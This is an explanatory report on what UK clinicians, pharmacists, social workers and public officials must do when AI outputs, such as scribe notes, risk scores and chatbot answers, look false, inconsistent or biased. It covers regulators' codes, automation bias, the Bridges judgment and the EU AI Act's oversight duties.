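# Questioning AI outputs at work: what clinicians and public servants owe, and where that duty ends

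## What are professionals asked to do when an AI output looks wrong?

Doctors, nurses, social workers and officials now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work. AI tools mark shadows on X-rays, estimate how likely a patient is to have cancer, draft consultation notes and answer typed questions. Anything such a tool produces for a professional is an AI output. Because some outputs are wrong, health services and other public bodies tell staff to question and report those that look false, inconsistent or biased.

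NHS England, which oversees the National Health Service (NHS) in England, says staff who have "any concerns or questions about the results" of an AI tool should raise them within their organisation, usually through clinical management. A nurse, for example, would normally go to the ward manager. This advice is in *Artificial intelligence guidance for health and care professionals* (last edited 11 May 2026), the staff section of *Artificial Intelligence*, an NHS England page on information governance, or how to handle people's data lawfully. NHS England gives false outputs and inconsistent results as examples of what might prompt a concern, and adds that irregular results may indicate bias or inaccuracy in the system's training data. Professionals still make the final decision about care using their own judgement, in consultation with the patient.

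NHS England asks a nurse only to raise a question when an AI output looks wrong, not to prove that the tool is faulty or explain the fault. It gives two reasons for speaking up, one clinical and the other about data, since a hospital that acts on skewed results may also be using people's information unfairly. In the section for data-protection staff, it asks for concerns to be passed on to the developers so that they can improve the algorithm. The page does not explain how to recognise a false output or how long to spend looking for one.

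### The tools

An image reader analyses X-rays or scans, such as mammograms, and marks what may be abnormal for a radiologist to assess. A risk score is a number, or a flag derived from one, that estimates how likely something is. NHS England mentions a tool that helps general practitioners find patients at risk of cancer earlier, and systems that predict how long a patient will stay in hospital. An AI scribe records a consultation or interview, transcribes it and drafts a note or letter from the transcript. UK bodies call this ambient voice technology, and *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 27 such products in use in England. A general chatbot, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, answers whatever the user types. NHS England cautions that users can use Copilot for purposes their organisation has not approved.

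Chatbots and the newer scribes run on large language models, which build text by predicting a likely next word from the words before it. In February 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, held a workshop on the consequences. Participants noted that text produced this way is plausible but not necessarily true, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is a record of the discussion and not formal policy.

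Some AI outputs are easier to check than others. A GP can compare an AI scribe's note with what the patient said ten minutes earlier. A risk score is harder to fault in a single case, because a patient given a 2 per cent chance of cancer may turn out to have it without that showing the score was wrong. For this reason, NHS England wants patient records to present such figures as statistical predictions rather than facts.

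### Checking, overruling and raising a concern

NHS England's few sentences combine several acts, and a professional can do any one of them without the others.

Checking means comparing the AI output with something outside it, such as the patient, the scan, the recording or a drug reference. It comes before anyone suspects a fault. NHS Midlands and Lancashire's practical guide for NHS organisations, *Deploying AI Technologies* (2025), rejects the assumption that AI outputs are good enough without human oversight. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (March 2026) makes users accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. They must check the AI scribe's notes every time and correct mistakes before adding them to the record. If the scribe has also translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to confirm the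 translation.

NHS England allows organisations to delete the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary. If they do, they lose the best evidence for checking the summary later, so a quick glance before signing may be the last real check it gets.

Overruling means deciding a case differently from the output. A clinician overrules an AI scribe by editing its draft. A GP might overrule a low risk score by referring the patient for tests because something in the patient's manner or history worries her. Overruling does not imply that the tool was at fault. The GP may know a fact that the software did not have, or the patient may have refused the treatment that the tool recommended.

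Raising a concern means telling someone with the power to act that a tool, or the way people use it, may be faulty, in order to protect the next patient. The professional regulators' codes contain similar duties. A doctor who deletes an invented medicine from a draft note has protected the patient in front of her, but the AI scribe will go on producing drafts as before. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (third version, published 29 July 2026) treats correcting outputs and raising concerns separately. Users review and approve each output, and organisations also run processes for reporting errors and safety concerns.

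In 2025, the NHS invited a man in his twenties in London to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, a blog account of the case, reports that a nurse who saw him the next day for a blood test questioned the diabetes entry in his record. The entry came from a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The summary listed chest pain, probable heart disease, type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses, and it named a nonexistent "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The man had actually had tonsillitis.

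According to the NHS representative, a member of staff had spotted problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Fortune (2025) noted that tools in Annie's category require a clinician to review outputs before they enter the record, and that the practice appeared not to have dealt with the errors first. The representative called the incident a one-off human error. That is a fair description of saving the wrong file, but it leaves out that the tool invented a hospital. That problem could be addressed only by raising a concern about Annie itself, not by correcting the man's record.

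### False, inconsistent and biased outputs

A false output misstates the facts of the case or the evidence. For example, Digital Trends reported in *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* that AI scribes had added psychiatric medicines such as Prozac to charts when nobody had mentioned them in the consultation. This is second-hand reporting, but reports of similar cases give names and details. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) described a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and then found a medical letter listing a history of drug use that she says never happened. Engineers and regulators call such invented content a hallucination.

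Other false outputs distort real information. Digital Trends also described a scan report with the words "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis. The AI tool left out "null", so the patient's notes recorded the disease. In other cases the tool confused two drugs with similar names.

Some fabrications are much harder to spot than a stray antidepressant. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes and found that two of them wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls, where no examination could have taken place. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still included an examination section describing the rash. In Ontario, evaluators tested 20 scribes on simulated consultations before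 the province recommended them to doctors in 2024, and the provincial auditor general later reviewed the evaluators' comments. Nine of the 20 had fabricated content, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, including "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported from the same audit that 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Those were early products, and today's may do better. But a normal finding that nobody made looks routine, so a busy doctor has little reason to question it.

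The clinician who was in the room and the patient can both spot a false output by comparing it with the facts of the case. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the statutory champion for patients, includes several accounts from patients who caught errors their clinician had missed. One of them, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected, and the service told them it was a typo. A doctor who opens the record a year later has no memory of the appointment and, in many places, no recording of it, so a false entry, such as a rash the patient never had, looks like something a colleague saw.

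None of these cases shows how common false outputs are. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians do in their own notes, and Fox and colleagues found that their error count depended heavily on how strictly they told reviewers to judge.

An output is inconsistent when it differs from another output for the same or a materially similar input and nothing in the case explains the difference. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot in the morning whether a patient with poor kidney function needs a lower dose of an antibiotic, and the answer is yes. She asks again in the afternoon, in the same words, and the answer is that the standard dose will do. MHRA notes that language models can give varied responses to one prompt. This happens because they commonly pick each next word partly by chance from among the likely ones. Differences in wording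 alone are harmless. A difference matters when it would change what the pharmacist does and no new fact, such as a fresh blood test, explains it.

When an AI tool answers the same question inconsistently, each answer may look sound by itself. People can notice the fault by repeating the question, but they rarely do so in ordinary work. A consultation happens once, and a radiologist usually has no reason to run a scan through the software twice. Inconsistency therefore tends to surface only when two colleagues happen to ask the same question. Asking a chatbot again is a quick test that shows at least one answer is wrong if the two conflict, but matching answers may both be wrong. Developers can test for inconsistency more thoroughly. AutoMedica, which makes a question-answering tool for clinical guidelines, added measures against such variation so that it could document consistent responses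 to identical inputs.

Bias in an AI tool is a pattern of outputs that are systematically worse or less favourable for one group without justification. Suppose GPs in a region use a cancer-risk score on two groups of patients, and 50 people in each group have cancer. The score flags 45 of them in the first group and 35 in the second, so it misses 5 people in one group and 15 in the other. A GP who looks after two of those 15 sees two missed cancers, but every such score misses some, and neither patient's file contains anything unusual. The problem shows only when someone compares the misses in the two groups, which requires knowing each patient's group and collecting outcomes from more patients than one professional is likely to see. Even then, a difference alone doesn't prove bias, because it may be justified, as when a score rates older patients higher because cancer is more common among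 them.

NHS England warns that AI scribes may do less well with some accents, with people who speak English as a second language, and with speech impairments. Healthwatch England heard from a patient with a communication disability whose AI-written notes did not match what the patient remembered or had meant to say. To the GP, this is a false output that needs correcting, but only an audit of a large number of notes could show whether the scribe does worse for disabled speakers in general.

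NHS England says that irregular results may indicate bias, but a clinician should not assume that they do, because a badly placed microphone, a mistyped entry or chance can also cause them. A professional can report a problem without settling whether bias caused it. If she reports exactly what she saw, with the case and the date, her manager has something to investigate.

### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

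All of this depends on someone checking the output, and people check less carefully when a machine has already supplied an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated output more than it deserves instead of checking it oneself. NHS England lists it among the risks of AI scribes, and participants in the MHRA workshop described it as a false sense of security. They also thought that even experienced reviewers may miss a hallucination. University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* points to time pressure as one reason, and gives an example a tired reader might well miss, in which a doctor advises a patient to quit smoking but the note records advice on avoiding house fires.

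The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the professional acts on a wrong output, as when a GP signs the note with the invented antidepressant or a pharmacist gives the dose that the chatbot got wrong. In an omission error, the professional misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a small tumour that the image reader left unmarked. A doctor who checks an output properly and is still deceived has made a mistake, but not one caused by this bias, because she did not let the machine's answer replace her own work. Professionals can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting outputs that are right.

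The word "omission" has two senses here. Auditors of scribes and the MHRA use it for gaps in what a tool produces. In the Ontario tests, for example, 17 of the 20 scribes left out important details about a patient's mental health. Such a gap leads to an omission error, in the sense used for automation bias, when a professional relies on the note and so fails to notice that the patient is unwell.

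NHS England's advice to raise concerns about odd results deals much better with commission errors, such as an invented drug, than with omission errors, such as a missed tumour. Someone reading the output can see the invented drug and question it. A radiologist looking at a scan the software left unmarked sees nothing odd, so she may have no concern to raise. She can find a tumour the software missed only if she reads each scan herself, whether or not the software has marked it.

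## Is this a new duty for doctors, nurses and pharmacists?

The duty is mostly not new. The regulators that license health professionals, and can strike them off, already had rules that lead to much the same conduct as NHS England's advice to question odd results. That advice alone could be mistaken for another workplace policy, because NHS England oversees a health service and does not license anyone. Under the regulators' rules, doctors are responsible for their decisions whatever they used to reach them, and nurses must speak up about anything that endangers patients. Since 2024 the regulators have mainly explained how those rules apply to AI. They have said far less about how thoroughly a professional must check an output.

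### From the medical code to AI

The General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors, physician associates and anaesthesia associates in the UK and sets the standards they work to. The MHRA, not the GMC, approves AI tools. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, an undated Q&A page, applies the existing standards to AI.

Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. If the GP relies on the low cancer-risk score and decides against a referral, she would have to justify that decision much as she would if she had relied on a blood test. The GMC does not explicitly tell doctors to check AI outputs, but the need to check follows from this responsibility, because a doctor can hardly justify a decision if she never looked at the basis for it.

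The duty to report has a firmer basis. Paragraph 73 of the 2024 edition of *Good medical practice*, the GMC's main code, requires doctors to report adverse incidents involving medical devices if these put someone's safety at risk or "have the potential to do so". The GMC's examples of devices are software, diagnostic tests and digital tools, including those that use AI. It chose this wording because doctors had said its guidance on reporting could be clearer about software, apps and AI. So the 2024 edition seems mostly to have clarified an existing duty.

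The words about potential harm widen the duty a good deal. Suppose an AI scribe drafts "no known allergies" for a patient who has just described a reaction to penicillin, and the GP corrects the draft before signing it. Nobody was harmed, but the same error could injure a patient if another doctor missed it. On a plain reading of paragraph 73, she should report the error as well as correct it. She would not have to report a misspelt street name. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative, since it may not have been designed or sold as a medical device.

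A doctor can also raise concerns about a tool before anything has gone wrong. If she thinks a system she has to use may put patients at risk of harm, the GMC refers her to *Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety*, its ordinary guidance for any danger to patients. For example, if a hospital installs software tested only on adults, a doctor on its children's ward could object on the first day.

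The GMC also limits what doctors are responsible for. It accepts that many of them have no part in developing, buying or updating AI tools. Anyone who creates, tests or updates a tool, whether a developer, an employer or a doctor, remains responsible for that work once the tool is in use. So the GP who signs a note is responsible for the note, but not for the scribe's tendency to produce made-up medicines. The GMC says it cannot tell doctors what to do in individual situations.

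### Nurses, pharmacists and regulators abroad

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) registers nurses, midwives and nursing associates in the UK. Section 16 of its code, *Professional standards of practice and behaviour for nurses, midwives and nursing associates*, requires them to act without delay if they believe that patients are at risk. They must raise their concerns and, if necessary, escalate them. The NMC's guidance on this section, *Raising Concerns*, calls this a professional duty.

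Belief in a risk is a low threshold, which suits AI. A nurse who sees an AI scribe drop an allergy from two notes in one week has enough reason to tell her manager. The code also requires nurses to speak up immediately if someone asks them to practise beyond their role, experience and training. That seems to cover a nurse whose manager gives her an AI triage tool but no training in how to use it.

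Section 16 is about speaking up, however, and does not deal with the checking that has to come first. By November 2025 the NMC had received over 12,500 responses to a survey about its code, and its *Initial feedback on the Code calls for greater focus on AI* (2025) reported that respondents were keen to see clearer standards on AI tools. People who answer such a survey may care more about the subject than their colleagues do, but the regulator has acted on the feedback. In July 2026 the NMC (2026) announced a consultation, from September to December, on the first new code in more than a decade, with proposals on the safe and effective use of AI. It is drafting these rules while still learning how nurses use AI, which its annual survey asked about for the first time only in June 2026 (NMC, *Survey of nursing and midwifery workforce seeks views on AI and workplaces*, 2026).

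Pharmacists have more explicit instructions. The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacists, pharmacy technicians and pharmacies, explains what it expects of them under its existing standards in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026). They should review AI outputs for accuracy, bias and misleading information, and raise concerns about errors or risks in line with the duty of candour, the professional duty to be open when something goes wrong. If someone complains, the GPhC may investigate whether a pharmacist used professional judgement properly when working with an AI tool. The president of the Royal College of Pharmacy welcomed the statement's "helpful clarity", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacy regulator publishes AI position statement* (2026).

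Reviewing outputs for bias is a lot to ask of one pharmacist, though, because bias rarely shows in a single prescription. She can find out which patients a tool works badly for and take more care with them. The GPhC also asks pharmacy owners to monitor and review their AI tools, which is a more realistic way to find bias.

The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (March 2026) starts from the same principle as the GMC, that doctors remain responsible for all their clinical decisions. It adds that doctors should check, "as far as is reasonably practicable", that an output is accurate and right for the individual patient before using it in care or putting it in the record. The guidance covers AI scribes, AI built into medical devices and tools that manage a doctor's inbox, since a misfiled test result can delay treatment. It has no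 paragraph on reporting a faulty tool, a step that UK regulators stress.

New Zealand doctors should also note in the record when AI has influenced a decision. If they reject an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient, they should write down why. They aren't asked for reasons when they accept one, unless the use of AI is outside usual practice. Recording why they overruled the tool could help the patient and the next doctor. But it makes disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing, which gives doctors who may already trust the tool too much an incentive to accept its recommendations.

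Professional bodies for nurses in the US and Australia have taken a similar position. The American Academy of Nursing, in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, supports AI that assists nurses' clinical judgement but does not replace it. The Australian College of Nursing called for strong governance around AI in a statement covered by Hospital + Healthcare's *Recommendations for safely navigating AI in nursing* (2024). Neither body licenses nurses, so these statements lack the disciplinary force of a regulator's code.

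### Consent, knowing the tool and the employer's part

The regulators agree that the professional remains accountable, but they differ more on what she must tell patients. The Medical Council of New Zealand says a doctor needs informed consent to use any tool that records the consultation, to share a patient's details outside the main medical record, or to use them to train AI in a way that could identify the patient. She also needs consent when AI plays a significant role in diagnosis, treatment or the delivery of care. For low-risk uses, a simple statement to patients is enough.

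The GMC has no such list. It expects doctors to discuss the technology with the patient, including its uncertainties and the other options, so that the patient can make an informed decision. The GPhC wants pharmacists to explain how they are using AI and to seek consent "where necessary", but it does not say when that is, so a British pharmacist with an AI scribe cannot tell from her regulator's statement alone whether she has to ask. A New Zealand GP knows that she must ask before switching on a similar tool and record whether the patient consented.

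Telling patients that AI drafted their notes also helps to catch errors, since it gives them a reason to read the notes closely. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations in September that could give UK patients a right to know when AI is involved in their care, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

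New Zealand again gives the most specific guidance on understanding the tool. Doctors should know whether a product uses AI, what it is for, and its main capabilities and limitations, but they need not be AI or IT experts. The GPhC asks for much the same, and also for knowledge of the tool's biases and for relevant training. The GMC relies on its general rules that doctors work within their competence and keep up to date, and says only that they are likely to need training as AI spreads. All of this assumes that someone has told staff what the limitations are, since a doctor cannot work out from a risk score that, for example, its developers left out patients over 80.

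That makes the employer important, but regulators differ in their power over employers. The GPhC registers pharmacies as well as people, so it can set expectations for owners, who should check that AI tools are safe and suitable before using them, assess the risks, train staff and monitor how the tools perform. GPhC inspectors will look for evidence of this. The GMC and the NMC regulate individuals and cannot inspect a hospital in the same way. The Medical Council of New Zealand encourages employers to support doctors' training, but a doctor who uses a tool that no employer, institution or professional body has endorsed must take reasonable steps to satisfy herself that it is safe. A GP working alone with a chatbot subscription would have to do by herself the checks that a hospital would give to a team.

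The National Commission would put more of this duty on organisations. Its 44 recommendations, which are still proposals, include contracts that clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers, and training from providers for staff who use AI, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*.

### How much checking is enough?

The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. On 27 February 2026 it held an online workshop with the University of Bristol on how to guide professionals who use AI. The PSA's workshop report, *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals who use AI* (2026), lists as participants 17 service users, 16 people from regulators, one from an accredited register (for occupations that the law does not regulate) and four others.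 The organisers did not include professionals who use AI because they wanted to avoid duplicating events that the National Commission was holding for professional bodies, such as the royal colleges.

Participants broadly thought that guidance should start from existing standards and help professionals apply them to AI. They saw little need for wholly new ethical principles. One group compared AI scribes with dictaphones. Professionals have long dictated notes for someone else to type, and they have always had to check the typed notes and sign them off.

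The comparison works for responsibility but less well for checking. A typist may mishear the name of a drug, but she is unlikely to write up an examination that never took place. Sixteen of the 38 participants behind this conclusion also came from regulators, which would have to write and enforce any new standards. People who had spent the week correcting AI scribes' notes might have seen more need for new or more detailed rules.

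Some participants objected that general rules give too little help. One warned that guidance meant to cover every use of AI could become so generic that "it stops saying anything". Others asked how professionals would know that an output was wrong.

One of the workshop's invented cases shows the limits of this objection. A social worker with a heavy caseload uses an AI tool to summarise a meeting with a service user called Kai. The summary wrongly records suicidal thoughts. She scans the transcript for a couple of minutes and files the summary, and Kai goes through an urgent mental health assessment that is unnecessary and distressing. Existing standards make her responsible for an accurate record, but they do not specify beforehand whether a couple of minutes is enough or whether she should compare the summary with the transcript line by line.

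In another case, a student nurse attaches an AI monitor designed for adults to a four-year-old who has fainted. The child's heart rate is low for her age but normal for an adult, so the monitor raises no alarm. Studying the output for longer would have helped only if the nurse knew what was normal for a child. The advice to understand a tool's purpose is more useful here than the advice to review its output, because someone had to know that the monitor was using adult ranges.

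A third case is harder. An AI tool flags a tumour on a CT scan in an area that looks entirely clear to Lewis, the radiographer, and it cannot explain why. Hospital policy allows staff to follow the tool, and the patient wants treatment. Telling Lewis to use his professional judgement is little help, because the main reason to use the tool is that it may be able to detect changes before a human eye can. He can tell the rest of the team that he disagrees, but they still have to choose between treating a tumour that may not exist and possibly letting a real one grow.

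Defenders of general codes can fairly reply that medical codes do not say how many minutes a doctor should spend examining an abdomen either. She does what a competent colleague would do, and her regulator can judge her against that. This seems good enough for AI scribes, because professionals have been correcting letters and notes for decades. It works less well for image readers and risk scores, where there is less shared practice to appeal to. The PSA's report also notes an absence of case law on AI in health and social care, so the courts have not yet set a standard.

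The report suggests a middle course, in which a regulator could require professionals to check that a tool is approved for the intended use, follow the guidance on using it, scrutinise the output for "face validity" and report errors and concerns. This is more helpful than a general appeal to judgement. It would also put pressure on employers, since staff can report errors only if there is somewhere to report them. But face validity means little more than looking plausible, so "no masses found", which one scribe in the Ontario tests made up, would easily pass.

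A written minimum could also help staff get the time they need. Participants feared that employers would use the hours saved by AI to book more patients, leaving professionals responsible for outputs they had no time to check. One group thought that a professional could show guidance to her employer and insist on time for checking; general codes give her less support for this.

It is unclear how far regulators can go in defining responsibility. In evidence to the National Commission, the Professional Standards Authority argued that regulators should be able to set out its boundaries. According to the report of the Authority's own workshop, however, they probably cannot say exactly where responsibility lies, because that is for the law. In *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare*, the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, calls for clear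 legal liability and for doctors to be able to challenge AI decisions. Regulators can still describe what a careful check of an AI scribe's note involves without waiting for the courts to decide who is liable for a mistake.

### The first complaints

Few complaints have tested any of this so far. The Health Service Journal published the first figures in July 2026 (HSJ, 2026). The GMC received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI, each about a different doctor, and six more, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The NMC received its first four in 2025 and one in 2026, all about different people.

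The GMC closed six of the eight complaints from 2025 at triage, the first assessment of every complaint. It investigated the remaining two and closed one, while the other was still open when HSJ published its figures. One of the five nursing cases went to a full investigation. HSJ gave no outcomes for the six complaints the GMC received in 2026.

Eight complaints is very few compared with the 10,717 that members of the public alone made to the GMC about doctors' fitness to practise in 2025, according to Mondaq's *An Overview Of The GMC Fitness To Practise Process For Doctors*. The GMC investigates only those serious enough to raise a concern about a doctor's fitness to practise. Mondaq's *Press Round Up* (2026) reported that 90 per cent of the cases that reached a tribunal in 2025 involved criminal convictions or misconduct, such as dishonesty or sexual misconduct. A doctor who once misses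 an invented line in a note therefore seems unlikely to end up before a tribunal for that alone. A doctor who claimed to have checked notes she had never opened would be at greater risk, because that would be dishonest.

The low numbers are not good evidence that professionals check AI outputs well. Eastern Eye noted that around 40 per cent of UK GPs reportedly use AI scribes, but patients can complain about an AI error only if they notice it and know that AI was involved. Some complaints may not be about missed errors at all, since "inappropriate use" could also mean typing a patient's details into a public chatbot. Other staff cannot learn from these cases how much checking is enough without knowing what the investigated clinicians did and what their regulators thought a careful colleague would have done.

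## What must civil servants, social workers, police officers and public managers do?

A doctor who signs a false note answers to the GMC, but most public officials have no professional regulator, because nobody needs to be on a professional register to award benefits, run a council department or write briefings for ministers. Their duty to question an AI output comes from the codes of conduct attached to their jobs and from public law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. The codes bind individual officials, while public law mostly binds their employer, which can break it even when every member of staff has behaved well.

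### Codes of conduct

The Civil Service Code, which is part of a UK civil servant's terms of employment, requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Honesty includes correcting errors as soon as possible and never knowingly misleading ministers or Parliament.

Suppose an official asks a chatbot how many councils run a certain scheme, and gets the answer 140 with a survey named as the source. If she pastes the figure into a briefing without opening the survey, she has fallen short on objectivity, even if the figure turns out to be right. She has not been dishonest, since she believed it. But if she later discovers that the survey does not exist and still lets the minister use the figure, she has been dishonest.

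The code therefore covers checking and correcting quite well, but it is weaker on reporting a faulty tool. A civil servant who is asked to act against the code can complain to her manager, to a nominated officer and eventually to the Civil Service Commission. That would include being told by a manager to approve AI outputs unread. But these routes deal with people's conduct, and the code has no equivalent of the GMC's rule that doctors report devices that could put patients at risk.

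The Civil Service Code does not apply to councils or police forces. Councils have their own staff codes, which usually draw on the Seven Principles of Public Life, including objectivity, accountability and honesty. Police officers work under statutory standards of professional behaviour and can lose their jobs for breaching them. These standards include diligence as well as honesty, so an officer who passes on an unchecked AI output could breach them without lying.

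Social workers are the main exception, because they have a register. Social Work England's 2019 professional standards require them to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records, document how they reach their decisions, and challenge systems and processes where necessary to uphold the standards. There is no special rule for AI drafts, so a social worker is as responsible for an AI summary she approves as for one she writes herself.

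The requirement to document decisions matters more than it may seem when AI drafts the record. A social worker can check a drafted account of a home visit against what she saw. But if the tool also drafts an explanation of why a child should stay with his parents, and she signs it because it sounds sensible, the file contains reasoning that nobody did. Even if every fact in it is correct, it would mislead a court or a later social worker about how she reached the decision.

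### What the AI Playbook adds

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025), the main AI guidance for officials, sets out ten principles for departments and other public bodies. Under the fourth, "meaningful human control at the right stages", people should validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced, and teams should give users a way to report problems and prompt a human review. Nobody can read every reply from a public chatbot before it goes out, so control there has to come from testing before launch and regular checks afterwards.

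In its advice on data protection, the UK Government tells officials to treat an AI output about a person as a "statistically informed guess", not a fact. For example, a fraud flag on a benefits claim is a reason to look at the claim, but it doesn't show that the claimant lied. Officials should also consider how a wrong output would affect the decision, and give people a way to correct factual errors about themselves.

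Much of the Playbook is for the teams that buy, build and run AI tools. It tells a caseworker that someone ought to give her a way to report problems, but it offers her less help with the output on her screen. A shorter version of the principles, on the UK Government's AI Knowledge Hub in July 2026, says more bluntly that AI outputs are not always accurate and that officials must verify them. This is closer to an instruction but, like the health regulators' codes, it doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

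Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) explains why such an instruction may fail. It came out of the development of Assist, a generative AI tool for government communicators. The toolkit argues that a human reviewer needs enough time, relevant expertise, and the authority or psychological safety to challenge what the AI produces. Without these, putting a person "in the loop" may achieve little.

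Its invented example is Sarah, a hiring manager who must check the quality of an AI tool's scores before she shortlists candidates. She reads the short rationale given for each score, finds them all plausible and changes nothing. Her employer made the training optional, and she assumes it would not have supplied an unreliable tool. Sarah has arguably done what the rules asked of her, yet if the tool marks down one group of applicants, her review has not protected them. As with the cancer-risk score, the pattern would show only across many cases, and it is her employer's job to look for it.

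### The employer's duty to look for bias

English law already requires public bodies to do that work. Under the public sector equality duty (section 149 of the Equality Act 2010), they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever they exercise their functions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal explained what this means for a body that buys AI.

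South Wales Police tested live facial recognition. Cameras scanned faces in public places, and software compared them with a watchlist of people the police wanted to find. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the system had probably scanned in Cardiff, challenged the force in court. He argued, among other things, that the software might produce more false matches for women and people from ethnic minorities.

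The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The force still lost on this point because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. It also lost on privacy and data protection. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but the police could not hand their own legal duty to a supplier.

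South Wales Police also pointed out that an officer looked at every match before anyone approached a member of the public. The court accepted that this was a safeguard but held that it did not satisfy the equality duty. The duty concerns how a public body makes its decisions, and people can make mistakes too. An officer can reject a bad match by comparing two photographs, but she cannot learn from that comparison whether the system produces more bad matches for one group than for another.

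Under *Bridges*, a public employer that never tests an AI tool may break the law even if a professional always makes the final decision, so this common reassurance about AI is not enough. Due regard, however, is a duty to consider the question properly. A body that tests its software thoroughly can meet it even if the results are imperfect, although it may then face a separate claim for discrimination.

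The equality duty falls on the public body, not on individual staff, but what staff report can affect whether the body meets it. If a housing officer told her manager that a tool seemed to give disabled applicants lower priority, and the council did nothing, it would struggle to show that it had paid due regard to equality.

### When does human involvement count?

How data-protection law applies also depends on what the person reviewing an output really does. The Playbook describes the old rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which broadly prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing if they had legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive system, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make many such decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health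 records. They must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. Similar rules cover police work.

These safeguards apply to significant decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour) and lets ministers say more in regulations. Under the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, looked for reviewers who had the authority and competence to go against a recommendation and who actually considered it.

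A benefits officer who has three hours to approve or reject 120 AI recommendations has 90 seconds for each. That may be plenty for a simple change of address but far too little for a suspected fraud. If she can see only the recommendation and an "approve" button, her click adds almost nothing, and the decision probably counts as automated in law. If she can open the evidence, has time to read it when something looks odd and sometimes changes the result, her involvement looks meaningful.

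A public body can avoid the safeguards for automated decisions by claiming that a human made the decision, so it has an incentive to describe a quick click as a review. An officer who truthfully reports that she had no time to look at the evidence is therefore giving her employer legally important information as well as complaining about her workload.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include many of those used for policing, recruitment and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

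Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system in use. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately. A Dutch council that suspected a tool of rejecting valid claims, for example, would have to do more than tell its staff to be careful with it.

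These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The text also seems to overstate how much it helps to be aware of automation bias. Sarah could know all about it and still have no way to tell which of her plausible scores was wrong.

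### Computer evidence and the Post Office

When an official's case reaches a criminal court, English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. From the mid-1980s, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to prove that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. The courts then returned to an older presumption about mechanical devices.

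The Post Office prosecutions show how much harm can result when officials don't question a computer system's output. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, reported shortfalls at local branches, and prosecutors treated them as evidence of theft or false accounting by the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases the Post Office itself brought. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash most of the convictions.

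Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, and the courts' presumption that the computer was sound was only part of the trouble. A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records, and the Post Office failed to disclose material that would have helped the defence. Subpostmasters who could say only that the figures made no sense had little chance of rebutting it.

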